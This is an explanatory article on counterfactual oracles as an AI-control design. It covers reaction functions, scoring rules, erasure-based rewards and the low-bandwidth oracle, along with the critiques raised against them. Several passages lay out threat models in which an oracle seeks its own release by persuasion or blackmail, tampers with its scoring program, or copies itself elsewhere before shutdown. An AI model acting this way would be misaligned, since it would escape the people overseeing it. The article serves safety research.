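# Counterfactual Oracles: How They Are Designed and Formally Specified

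## Why an oracle's answer can change what it predicts

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system meant to affect the world only through its answers to questions. A counterfactual oracle is built to answer as if a hypothetical about its own output were true. The original design, from 2017, assumes that nobody reads the answer, while a more recent one assumes that the answer is some stated value. Both were designed this way because people act on forecasts, and their actions can change what was forecast.

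Researchers took up oracles as a way to get useful work out of a very capable system without first having to give it the right goals. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviews various methods of controlling such a system and concludes that an AI that only answers questions might be safer than an unrestricted one but remains potentially dangerous. One proposal is to "box" the system by closing every route through which it could affect its surroundings except a single output channel. Even if the box works perfectly, the AI can still affect the world through its answers, as *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out. Closing the output channel as well would remove that danger, but it would also make the system useless.

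Armstrong and O'Rourke model the oracle as a reward maximiser that picks one output from a list. They assume that at least one output on the list would eventually get the system released and earn it the highest possible reward. That output might work by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, or by subtle side effects that nobody notices at the time. A reward maximiser would pick it whatever the question was. The model is deliberately extreme, since a design that is safe against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should also be safe against a weaker one. But an answer can change what it predicts even without escape or persuasion, as when an oracle publishes an ordinary profit forecast and investors read it.

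### The reaction function

The reaction function, written f, is the map from a released answer q to the outcome (or the probability of the outcome) that follows when people read q. Armstrong and O'Rourke supply a convenient one. In their experiment an oracle forecasts the profits of fictional companies whose investors and customers pay attention to the forecast. If nobody sees the forecast, a company earns its baseline profit. If people do see it, the company earns 70% of the baseline plus 60% of whatever the oracle announced. For a company with a baseline of 6, that gives

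f(q) = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6q = 4.2 + 0.6q.

| Forecast announced | Profit that follows | Profit minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | – |
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 13.2 | −1.8 |

If an oracle correctly works out that the company would earn 6 with no forecast, and then announces 6, the announcement raises the profit to 7.8 and the forecast is wrong by 1.8. Announcing 7.8 instead raises the profit to 8.88, and announcing 8.88 raises it again. Each correction closes 40% of the remaining gap to 10.5, so the forecasts converge on that value. A forecast of 10.5 is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after people have read it. It is a fixed point of f, a value q for which f(q) = q.

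Silence is a separate case from any number, and in particular it differs from announcing zero. With no forecast the company earns 6; with a forecast of zero it earns 4.2, because a prediction of no profit frightens people off. The announcement that happens to leave the profit where silence leaves it is 3, which is a badly wrong forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives silence its own entry in the reaction function, f(∅), and reads it as the baseline with no information. (In life a conspicuous refusal to answer can be news in itself. The company example leaves this out.)

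*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "performative prediction" to machine learning for a prediction whose publication changes the thing predicted. Publishing a prediction can make it more or less likely to come true. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the familiar example of a central bank that predicts a recession, which leads firms to build fewer factories and makes a recession more likely. Traffic forecasts tend to have the opposite effect, since drivers crowd onto the road that was just described as empty.

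Social scientists debated whether forecasts can change what they predict long before anyone proposed an AI oracle. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts are invalidated by their own influence on the economy (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). Robert Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, using a bank run as an illustration, and Karl Popper later called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect" (Biggs, 2009, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by showing that if the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast and stays within a bounded range, at least one forecast will come true after publication.

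### What happens when the score depends on the realised outcome

Designers who want truthful forecasts usually use a proper scoring rule, a reward whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The most common one is negative squared error, which gives a smaller error a higher reward.

Suppose nobody reads the forecast and the company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, so it averages 6. A report of 6 has a squared error of 4 in either case. A report of 7 has a squared error of 9 or 1, which averages 5, and a report of 8 has an average squared error of 8. The expected squared error equals the variance of the profit, here 4, plus the squared distance between the report and 6. The forecaster can't change the variance, so it minimizes its expected squared error by reporting 6.

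That last step depends on the proviso. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, find it stated outright in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. Most later work makes the same assumption. For a company whose investors read the forecast it is false. Leaving the randomness aside again, the squared error of an announced forecast q is

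(q − f(q))² = (0.4q − 4.2)²,

which is 3.24 at q = 6 and zero at q = 10.5. The number that earned the best score when nobody was reading now carries a penalty, and the penalty shrinks with every step towards 10.5.

A forecast of 10.5 comes true because publishing it changes the profit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any improvement in a performative score into learning, which means fitting the forecast to the world as it currently responds, and steering, which means moving the world to fit the forecast. An announced forecast of 6 produces a profit of 7.8, for a squared error of 3.24. Judged against that same profit, a forecast of 10.5 is worse, with a squared error of 7.29. Publishing 10.5 raises the profit to 10.5 and reduces the error to zero, so all of the improvement comes from steering.

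With a company that does well out of the arrangement, this may look harmless. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, have a nastier example. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

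f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Now score the AI by squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. A forecast of 10% has an expected error of 0.09, and so does a forecast of 90%. The 60% forecast, though just as honest, has an expected error of 0.24, because an event close to a coin toss is hard to predict. None of the three gets the best score. That goes to announcing a run as certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely and brings the expected error down to 0.054. The top-scoring answer all but ruins the bank, and it also overstates the danger.

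Oesterheld and colleagues show that the second defect is the normal case. Under fairly mild conditions on how smooth and how varied the possible reaction functions are, there is almost surely no forecast strictly between the extremes that is both score-maximising and self-consistent. The company example avoids this defect because the forecast exactly determines the company's profit, so a self-consistent forecast has no error left to reduce. Self-consistency alone also guarantees little. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that predictors whose forecasts match the outcomes they induce can always be found efficiently, but also constructs cases where such a predictor explains none of the variation in those outcomes.

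The score in the bank example rewards small errors and has no term for what happens to the bank. Some outcomes are easier to predict than others, so when answers affect outcomes, the score also rewards answers that bring about the predictable ones. A procedure that tries many answers and keeps those that score well will tend to drift toward such answers, even if nothing inside the system represents a run on the bank as a goal. This drift can happen only if the outcomes that follow released answers affect the score, which is why so much of the design work on oracles concerns where the reward comes from.

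Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in *The Scientist AI*. An estimator that ignores the influence of its own forecasts risks systematic error, like the 1.8 in the company example, but one that accounts for this influence may acquire an incentive to select outputs that make its estimates come true. They look for a solution in the distinction between predicting what an answer would cause and choosing an answer for the sake of what it would cause. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make this distinction central to their proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In principle, a system could be very good at predicting the effects of its answers without ever choosing an answer to bring those effects about.

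### Observing an answer and setting it

Claims about what an answer "would cause" need some care, because a forecast is usually also evidence about what it predicts. Suppose the oracle announces each company's baseline as its forecast for the full set of companies in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, whose baselines range from 0 to 25. Someone who sees a forecast of 10 can infer that the company has a baseline of 10 and will earn 7 + 6 = 13. If someone overrides the oracle and posts a forecast of 10 for the company whose baseline is 6, investors react to the number as before, but the forecast is no longer evidence about the company. The company then earns 4.2 + 6 = 10.2.

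The override is an intervention. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, which changes its effects but gives no evidence about its causes. The standard notation is do(X = x). In the records of the 26 companies, profit is 1.3 higher for each extra unit of announced forecast. The announcement causes only 0.6 of that difference, and the other 0.7 arises because stronger companies get higher forecasts. Anyone who read the reaction function straight off those records would overestimate the effect of forecasts by more than a factor of two.

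*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) accordingly treats the deployment of a predictive model as an intervention. Boeken and colleagues also define correctness in terms of an intervention. A forecast F of an outcome Y is correct, on their definition, if F = P(Y | do(F)), meaning that F equals the distribution of Y that results from setting the forecast to F. For the company, the forecast that meets this condition is 10.5. An oracle that models its own report as a product of its training could treat the supposition "the answer is 10" as evidence that the company must be strong, so Heitzig has the oracle treat its report as an intervention.

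### Two questions to ask instead

"What will the company earn?" is an incomplete question when the answer depends on what people read. There are two ways to complete it so that the answer doesn't depend on the oracle's own reply.

The unread-answer question is what will happen if nobody sees the oracle's answer. For the company, the correct reply is 6, and the oracle's choice of reply can't change that because by hypothesis nobody reads it. The given-answer question is what would happen if the oracle's released answer were set to a stated value q. If q is 10, the correct reply is 10.2 whatever the oracle replies, because the question has already fixed what the public reads. In both cases, the assumption behind proper scoring rules, that the reply doesn't affect the outcome being predicted, holds again, at least on paper.

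Each question is the basis for an oracle design. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. In rare, randomly chosen cases, the system hides the answer from everyone, and the oracle can earn a reward only in those cases. The drawback is that people who do read the answer get a prediction for a world in which nobody read it, so they see 6 when the company goes on to make 7.8.

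The given-answer question is part of the design for the Scientist AI, a predictor under development at the research organisation LawZero. Fornasiere and colleagues propose to train it only on questions about how probable an event would be if its answer were q, worded to allow for its actual answer being different. The value of q varies from one question to the next, and enough replies trace out the whole reaction function, including the 7.8 that the other design misses. However, the replies don't determine which q to publish, and most values of q will never be published, so there will be no outcomes to check those replies against. Fornasiere and colleagues list the accurate evaluation of such hypotheticals as an open problem.

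## Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Somebody normally reads the oracle's answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke have the system occasionally hide it, which makes the hypothetical that nobody reads the answer true. They call this an erasure event, written E. An episode consists of one question, one answer and one reward, and it runs as follows.

1. A user asks about something that a machine will later be able to measure, such as a company's profit next year. Call the measured value F.
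2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random device decides whether E happens. The probability of E is a small number ε, say 1 in 100, and nothing the oracle does can change it.
4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the user see the answer, and from that point the user can do anything with it.
5. If E happens, nobody sees the answer. The system keeps it hidden until the profit figure comes in, and then a program compares the two and pays the reward.

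The order of events in step 4 matters. As Armstrong explains in the comments on *Oracle paper*, the forum post that announced the design, the episode is already over when the user starts reading. It continues until the outcome arrives only if the user never reads the answer. With ε at 1 in 100, the user loses only one answer in a hundred.

### Why the best answer is the unread forecast

The reward is

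R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward for an answer o is therefore

P(E | o) × E(S(F, o) | E, o).

(An E in front of a bracket is the usual sign for an expected value. The E after the bar is the erasure event.) The oracle can't affect the draw, so P(E | o) equals ε for every answer. And when E happens nobody reads o, so F has the same distribution whatever o was. That leaves

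ε × E(S(F, o) | E).

Multiplying every score by the same ε doesn't change which answer scores best, so the oracle's task is the same as ordinary forecasting, where the report doesn't affect the outcome.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a whole family of scores,

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o),

where g is a strictly convex function (its graph curves upwards) and g′ is its slope. Write m for E(F | E), the expected outcome given erasure. The expected score of an answer o is then g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the height at m of the straight line that touches the graph of g at o. A convex curve lies above all its tangents, so none of these lines can be higher at m than g(m), and only the tangent at m itself gets that high. The best answer is o = m, or in other words E(F | E).

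With g(o) = o², the score is 2Fo − o², which equals F² − (F − o)². This is negative squared error plus a term that the oracle can't affect. Other choices of g penalize errors differently. With g(o) = o ln o, for instance, a forecast that is 1 too high lowers the score by 0.075 when the right answer is 6, but by only 0.024 when it is 20.

For the company with a baseline of 6, the two kinds of episode favour different answers.

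| Answer | Squared error if erased | Squared error if read |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.24 |
| 7.8 | 3.24 | 1.17 |
| 10.5 | 20.25 | 0 |

Only the middle column affects the reward, so the oracle answers 6. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents this with a diagram of the actual and hypothetical worlds side by side. The state of the actual world doesn't influence the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that state.

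The scores 2Fo − o² and negative squared error differ by F², so they are interchangeable only while the forecast can't affect F, which the erasure ensures. If a designer used 2Fo − o² to reward answers that people do read, F would be 4.2 + 0.6o and the reward would be 8.4o + 0.2o². That grows without limit as o increases, so the oracle would report the largest profit it could write down. Under negative squared error, it would report 10.5.

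Armstrong and O'Rourke extend the scheme from questions with numerical answers to questions with a list of possible outcomes, where the oracle names the most likely outcome and gives its probability. The same family of scores can handle these questions if F is 1 when the named outcome occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and g increases as well as curving upwards. The best expected score for naming an outcome of probability p is g(p), so the oracle does best by naming the outcome with the highest p.

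It's easy to get this wrong. Suppose the three possible outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With g(p) = p², the best expected scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the first outcome. With plain negative squared error, they are −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16, so the oracle would name the least likely outcome, because it can forecast whether that one will occur with the smallest error.

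### Where the idea came from

This scheme does not deceive the oracle. Even if the oracle correctly predicts that people will almost certainly read its answer, it answers for the rare case in which nobody does, because its reward depends only on that case.

Armstrong first worked this out for AI systems in general. Armstrong (2015), in *False thermodynamic miracles*, imagines a signal travelling down a wire through a noisy gas. The signal nearly always gets through, but there is a minute chance that the random motion of the molecules wipes it out and writes another signal in its place. Call that event X. Armstrong gives the AI a utility equal to some constant C in every world where X doesn't happen, so it maximises

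P(¬X) × C + P(X) × u(X, A),

where u is an ordinary utility function and A stands for everything else relevant to it. If the AI can't affect P(X), the first term is fixed and the second is u times a fixed number. The AI then does whatever would be best if X were certain, however improbable X is.

In Armstrong's example, the wire leads to a second AI, which turns on only if it receives one particular code of 100 binary digits. The designers send that code. The first AI expects the code to arrive, but its utility depends only on worlds in which noise has replaced the code with 100 random digits. The chance that random digits match the code is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the first AI acts as if the second will almost certainly stay off.

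A commenter on the post pointed out that this differs from an ordinary false belief. Suppose a device helps slightly if X happens and destroys the Earth if it doesn't. Someone who thought X was very likely might still leave the device alone, in case they were wrong. An AI whose utility is constant in every world where X doesn't happen would use it. The oracle is similarly indifferent to what happens when people read its answers. Its reward gives it no reason to manipulate readers or to avoid harming them, so an honest forecast that sets off a bank run doesn't reduce its reward.

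In the comments, Armstrong mentions an oracle whose utility depends only on worlds where nobody reads its message. In a short post from the same year, he called this a standard trick and recommended it as the default for any oracle whose design allows it. In July 2016, he posted the abstract of a draft paper in *Three Oracle designs* (Armstrong, 2016), which called the design the "Counterfactually Unread Agent" and listed two others, a "Verified Selective Agent" and a "Virtual-world Time-bounded Agent". According to the abstract, the first two of these three designs remain safe if the implementation is slightly imperfect, but the third does not.

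The paper with O'Rourke came out in late 2017. An early abstract describes the problem in cryptographic terms, with Alice wanting answers from her oracle without letting it pass key information to an eavesdropper called Eve. The paper keeps the counterfactual oracle and pairs it with a low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a short list. The last version dates from June 2018 and also circulates under the title of the 2016 draft, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*.

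A companion paper contains the general theorem. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if its expected probability, at any point in the agent's history, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Let Z be an unriggable event, and let an agent maximise

R′ = I_Z × c + (1 − I_Z) × R

for some constant c. The theorem is that this agent behaves exactly like one that maximises R and treats Z as impossible. In the oracle's case, Z is "somebody reads the answer" and c is zero.

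Their running example is a robot that gives out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Humans check the IDs of 1% of guests, and the robot loses a point whenever a check catches it in a mistake. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. The robot earns about 0.5 points per guest if it goes by how old people look, but 0.99 if it gives everybody a wristband, so it gives everybody one. If it instead earns points only on guests whom a human checks, it behaves as if humans checked everyone. Giving a wristband to someone under 18 would then gain it nothing, so it gives them only to guests it believes are adults. The human check serves the same purpose here as erasure does for the oracle.

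Later designs try to work without real erasures. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposes an oracle that chooses its answer by planning in a model of the world where people always see a blank screen, while real users always get the answer. Blank screens then never appear in the records from which the oracle learns, so it has to predict people's behaviour in a situation it has never observed. Holtman interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures as a kind of exploration that supplies the missing data. Data from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question could be a substitute, because that answer told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. Bengio and colleagues keep the effects of released predictions out of the training signal altogether.

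### What the argument takes for granted

The derivation takes only a few lines because it assumes a good deal about the world around the oracle.

If the oracle could influence the draw, the zero reward for read answers would no longer be a harmless constant. Suppose again that the unread profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. Under negative squared error, the oracle's best expected score in an erased episode is −4, which is worse than the zero it gets in a read episode, so it would gain by getting people to read its answers. Under 2Fo − o², its best expected score in an erased episode is 36, so it would gain by getting its answers erased. If the oracle cannot influence the draw, the choice between these scores makes no difference.

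The oracle also mustn't be able to predict the draw. If it could predict that people would read its answer, it could also predict that its reward would be zero whatever it said, and nothing in the reward would favour 6 over 600, or over something harmful. People get good answers only because the oracle has to answer before it can tell which episodes will be rewarded. In the discussion under *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, a critique from 2019, one commenter quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as saying of a closely related scheme that if the training cases are chosen at random, after the system has answered, and in a way it can't predict, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it learns from and the cases where people use it.

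The world in E must also not react to o. Suppose erasure leaks, and in one erased episode out of ten the forecast reaches investors anyway. The answer with the smallest expected squared error then moves from 6 to about 6.08, and if half of the erasures leak, it moves to 6.6. These shifts are small, which fits the 2016 abstract's claim about slight imperfections, but they are small because profit forecasts have mild effects. If some answer would get the system released and earn it an enormous reward, even a small chance of a leak could make that answer the best choice.

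Users can break this assumption without any leak. Someone whose answer has just disappeared will want to ask again, and if they publish the second answer, the forecast no longer goes unread in the erased episode. If the oracle gives the same answer both times, the profit is again 4.2 + 0.6o, and a procedure that rewards accurate answers will push the answer back towards 10.5. A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested making the oracle assume that all its later answers will disappear too. Armstrong replied that with n questions this describes a world of probability εⁿ, or one in a million for three questions at ε = 1/100, in which Alice would be very frustrated. Armstrong preferred to make ε smaller and forbid repeat questions.

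A second oracle causes a similar problem. Suppose two oracles forecast the same company's profit and each has its own random draw. When the system erases the first oracle's answer, investors still read the second's. If the second oracle forecasts 6, the profit is 7.8, and the first oracle learns to forecast 7.8. The second then learns from cases where investors read 7.8, and its forecast moves to 8.88. Both forecasts eventually reach 10.5, although every erasure worked as intended. A single draw that hides both answers would prevent this, provided that everyone who runs such an oracle agrees to share it. Armstrong and O'Rourke make their safety claims conditional on precautions about using several oracles.

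No human sees an erased answer, but the program that scores it still takes it as input. For a profit forecast, the program only has to subtract and square, and it's hard to see how a number could subvert that. Text answers are riskier. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. One entry had the oracle predict the best posts on a research forum and used a machine learning model to measure how closely the prediction matched the real posts. The entrant pointed out that the oracle might produce text that attacks the model. A critic under *Problems with counterfactual oracles* added that the highest-scoring output might be one that tampers with the scoring machine, and that no human could catch it because the design forbids them to look. The reply was to collect the correct answers before anything else is exposed to the oracle's output, and to score with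 a distance measure too simple to hack. I find no better answer in that exchange, and this one restricts the design to answers that a simple program can grade.

Armstrong also requires that the oracle run for a single episode, get its reward by the end of it, take no further questions in the meantime, and have no motive except to do well in that episode. If it cares about anything beyond that episode, the scheme fails quickly. A commenter on *Oracle paper* describes an oracle that answers every question with the same message K, written to secure its release, and waits for someone to read it. With ε at 1 in 100, the first K reaches a reader 99% of the time, and the oracle gives up only the small reward it might have earned from an erasure. Armstrong replied that designers give the oracle its reward, so they can define that reward to be episodic. This is a fair answer for the reward as specified,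 but whether a trained system ends up caring only about the current episode is a harder question.

Shutdown is meant to keep the oracle's reward at zero after people read its answer. If the oracle kept running, it could still receive reward from later events, and the effects of its answer would again influence that reward. One critic under *Problems with counterfactual oracles* doubted that operators could rely on shutdown, since a capable system needs some time to think and might use it to copy itself elsewhere. Another commenter considered shutdown over-engineered because a reward that covers only the current step is already enough. The second view is closer to the mathematics, which includes the zero reward but not the shutdown. But if a system does value reward from later episodes, a planned shutdown won't change that.

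An oracle might also treat its own answer as evidence. Suppose many similar oracles exist, and one of them concludes that if it outputs K, others like it have probably already done so, and one of those may be about to set it free. Its answer doesn't cause any of this, but its estimate of F given E and o now differs from its estimate of F given E alone, so the derivation no longer holds. The commenter who raised this on *Oracle paper* thought a superintelligence might well reason this way. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly concludes that an oracle blind to both kinds of influence would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default.

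### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on their 26 fictional companies. A neural network forecast each company's profit and learned only from the erased episodes, in which the company earned its baseline profit.

As training goes on, the network's error falls to zero on erased episodes but not on read ones. A fully trained network forecasts the baseline b, but when the forecast is read, the company earns 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b under the reaction rule. The forecast is therefore 0.3b too low, and the squared error is 0.09b². With baselines of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 25, the mean of b² is 212.5, so the average squared error on read episodes should level off at about 19.1. This figure is calculated from the rule, not measured in the experiment. The largest single error is for the company with a baseline of 25, which earns 32.5 when the network forecasts 25.

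More training can't remove that error, because the network is already giving the right answer to the question it was trained on. A network trained on read episodes instead would learn to forecast 1.75 times the baseline. It would be exactly right whenever people read its forecasts, but its average squared error on erased episodes would be about 120.

The experiment is weak evidence about safety. The network outputs one number per company and cannot persuade anybody, so the experiment could hardly have shown whether the reward restrains a system that can. It does show that ordinary training produces the unread forecast, as expected from the derivation, and it measures how much users lose as a result.

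Heitzig sees this drawback as a reason not to ask an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. Anyone who asks intends to read the answer, Heitzig argues, so it describes the wrong world. This objection is weaker when the forecast is a warning. As Holtman points out, people who ask an oracle about future dangers want its predictions to turn out false, because they mean to act on them.

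## Which questions an unread answer can settle

The erasure scheme works well for forecasting a company's profit. The profit appears in the accounts whether or not anyone reads the forecast, a program can score the answer by subtraction, and an investor who gets the unread figure is off by only 1.8. Many other questions people would like to ask an oracle fit the scheme less well.

### Getting an outcome to score against

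An erased answer can earn a reward only if something happens later that a program can compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. Suppose nobody tests the treatment after an erasure, and the scoring program enters 0 whenever it finds no trial results. The oracle then does best by forecasting 0 for every untested treatment, including the effective ones, and doctors who read its answers in the other 99% of episodes will think the treatments don't work. To get a useful answer, the users have to commit to running the trial whenever an erasure occurs. In the other episodes, they can read a forecast of the trial's result without running the trial.

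The same method works for choices. In *Contest*, Armstrong imagines a funder with a million possible AI safety projects. The funder commits to picking two teams at random if an erasure occurs, funding both for a year and judging which did better. The oracle names the team it predicts would beat its rivals most consistently. This gives the question an outcome, but feedback on the oracle's choice is very rare. The funder would pick the named team in only one of every 500,000 erased episodes, or one in 50 million questions at an erasure rate of 1%. Asking for a predicted score for every team would be better, because any pair the funder draws would then test two of the predictions.

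A question that a program can resolve may differ slightly from the one the user cares about. One contest entrant, who had been a forecaster in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled a question about whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. They signed one, and it broke down two days later. Most forecasters had doubted there would be a lasting peace and gave the treaty a low probability, so they scored badly. An oracle would score well by predicting the treaty, but that prediction is of little use to someone who wants to know whether there will be peace. Vaguer wording doesn't help much, because the oracle then has to predict the opinion of whoever judges the outcome.

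Wei Dai, who submitted many of the contest's entries, pointed out that an oracle can't predict a disaster severe enough to disable it or its feedback mechanism, so the absence of a warning may give a false sense of security. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an attack on the oracle, and an attack has a 90% chance of wrecking the scoring program. The oracle learns only when the program survives, which happens in the 50% of cases with no attack and the 5% with a failed attack. It will therefore put the chance of a failed attack at 5/55, or about 9%, and the chance of a successful one at zero, when the true chance of a successful attack is 45%.

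Another entrant proposed rewarding the oracle at the outset as if the attack would succeed, then correcting the reward if the program survived. Wei Dai thought this might work for an oracle directly programmed to pursue reward, but not for a trained one, which would still learn only from cases where the program survives. Wei Dai suggested instead treating any forecast of a failed attack as a warning that an attack may well succeed.

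### The wrong-world objection

Armstrong warned contest entrants that a counterfactual oracle's answer might not mean anything real to them, since it concerns a world they don't live in. In the wrong-world objection, Heitzig adds that people already know this when they ask, because they intend to read the answer.

That is a little too strong for a system with real erasures, where the asker has a 1% chance of ending up in the world that the oracle describes. (Heitzig is criticising oracles that merely suppose their answer has no effect.) When people do read the answer, how much the mismatch matters depends on the reaction function. Reading the profit forecast raises the company's profit by 30%, whereas reading a forecast of an asteroid's path doesn't change the path, at least until somebody can deflect asteroids. Heitzig proposes an oracle that reports a set of values, and proves that when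 f is constant, this set shrinks to a single number, the ordinary probability of the event, so the two designs give the same answer on such questions.

The objection is weakest for warnings, because people ask for them in order to prevent what they predict. For example, 200 people live on a flood plain and will all drown if they hear no forecast, but each extra death in the forecast persuades one more person to leave. The reaction function, which gives the number of deaths after a forecast of q deaths is read, is then f(q) = 200 − q. The unread answer is 200. If the villagers read it, everyone leaves and nobody dies, so the forecast is wrong by 200 but extremely useful. The self-consistent forecast is 100, which comes true because only 100 people leave and the other 100 drown. This seems to me to answer Heitzig's objection completely for questions of the form "how bad will it be if we do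 nothing?", as long as the readers understand that this is what they asked.

An unread answer doesn't help an investor who wants to know what the shares are worth, but Armstrong and O'Rourke note that once one oracle has shut down, users can run another to ask more questions. Suppose they publish the first answer, 6, and then ask a second oracle what the company will earn. The second oracle predicts earnings in a world where investors have read the first answer but nobody has read the second, so it replies 7.8. That figure stays correct if the investor keeps it private and does nothing to affect the company's profit. If the investor publishes it, the profit changes again.

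*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, describes a related arrangement in which one instance of the predictor answers as if its output were immediately deleted. A second instance then assesses whether revealing that answer might cause harm, without changing it. In the company example, the first instance would produce the 6, and the second would have to predict what would happen when investors saw it.

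### Where the read and unread answers agree

The low-bandwidth oracle, the other design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, has no erasures. People always read its answer, and its reward depends on what happens next. It picks the answer from a list L that the designers believe contains nothing dangerous. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and it's hard to see how either word could get the system released.

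Since people read every answer, the oracle can influence the outcome it is predicting. Armstrong and O'Rourke mark off the questions for which this does no damage. Let L include a blank answer ∅, which means that the oracle produces no output, and let R(o′) be the reward for an answer o′. The reward is top answer preserving if

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where argmax picks out the answer in L with the highest expected reward. In words, the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still the best one when people read what it says.

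The company example shows how this can fail. Suppose the question is whether the company will earn more than 5, and investors treat "yes" like a forecast of 6 and "no" like a forecast of 0. If investors see no answer, the company earns 6, so the correct unread answer is "yes". If they read "yes", the company earns 7.8, and if they read "no", it earns 4.2, so either answer is correct when read. Both earn the full reward, so the reward does not favour "yes", even though it leaves the company better off.

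If the threshold is 4 instead, a "no" still frightens investors, but the company earns 4.2 and the answer is wrong. Only "yes" earns the reward, as it would have if the oracle had stayed silent. If the threshold is 8, only "no" earns the reward. The question is top answer preserving whenever the threshold is outside the range 4.2 to 7.8. Inside that range, the oracle can make either answer come true.

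This condition is weaker than requiring that the answer have no effect. At a threshold of 4, the answer "yes" still raises the profit by 1.8, but it doesn't change which answer is right. Coarse questions can therefore be safe to ask even about quantities that react quite strongly to forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that for such questions, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same output as a counterfactual one. It also gets feedback on every answer, while a counterfactual oracle with a 1% erasure rate gets feedback on one in a hundred.

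Knowing which questions qualify is difficult. To check that 4 is a safe threshold and 5 isn't, a user needs to know what the company would earn after each answer, and someone who knew that would have little need for the oracle. In practice, people would have to rely on rough judgement or limit their own influence on the outcome. In one of Armstrong's sample questions, the user asks which of a thousand companies will gain most in value over a short period, and promises to invest in the chosen one discreetly.

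### Predicting work that people would otherwise do

The contest offered $350 for the best question for each type of oracle and $300 for other interesting ideas. Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize and half of the low-bandwidth prize, the latter for a proposal to predict where investigators would find evidence of serious crimes. The other half went to an entry in which the oracle picks the most useful line of criticism of a plan for building a safe AI.

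The best counterfactual entries all asked the oracle to predict what people would have produced if they had done some work themselves. Wei Dai's entry asked it to predict the best posts on a research forum, and another version asked it to predict articles in a future journal or newspaper. In another entry, the users promise that if the oracle stays silent, they will spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle tries to predict that message.

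This format deals with both of the earlier problems. There is always something to score against, because people do the work whenever an erasure occurs. They can even look at the question while they do it, as *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out, so long as they don't see the oracle's answer. The wrong-world objection also loses much of its force. A mathematical proof that people would have found in the unread world is just as valid in this one. (A negotiating strategy might not be, if the other side has read it too.)

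The main limit is the quality of the answers. When someone in the contest thread asked how an oracle could help with a question about the economic importance of coffee, a commenter suggested having it predict the essay an expert would write, but noted that this gives only human-level performance. It would still save time, because a research team could read the results of next year's work today.

The users do have to mean what they promise. At an erasure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one erasure in 200 questions is

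1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

so a laboratory that asks for 200 year-long projects has an 87% chance of having to carry out at least one of them. On average it will carry out two and get the other 198 for the cost of running the oracle, which is a very good bargain if the predictions are accurate. A participant in the contest suggested "erasure insurance" to cover the bad luck. If a project costs $100,000, a fair premium would be $1,000 per question.

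Armstrong and O'Rourke also let users put several questions under one erasure event and add up the rewards. With all 200 projects in one batch, the chance of having to do any work falls from 87% to 1%, but the laboratory would then have to do all 200 at once, so the expected number of projects is still two. If the laboratory couldn't complete 200 projects, an accurate oracle would predict that most of them never get finished, and its answers would be of little use.

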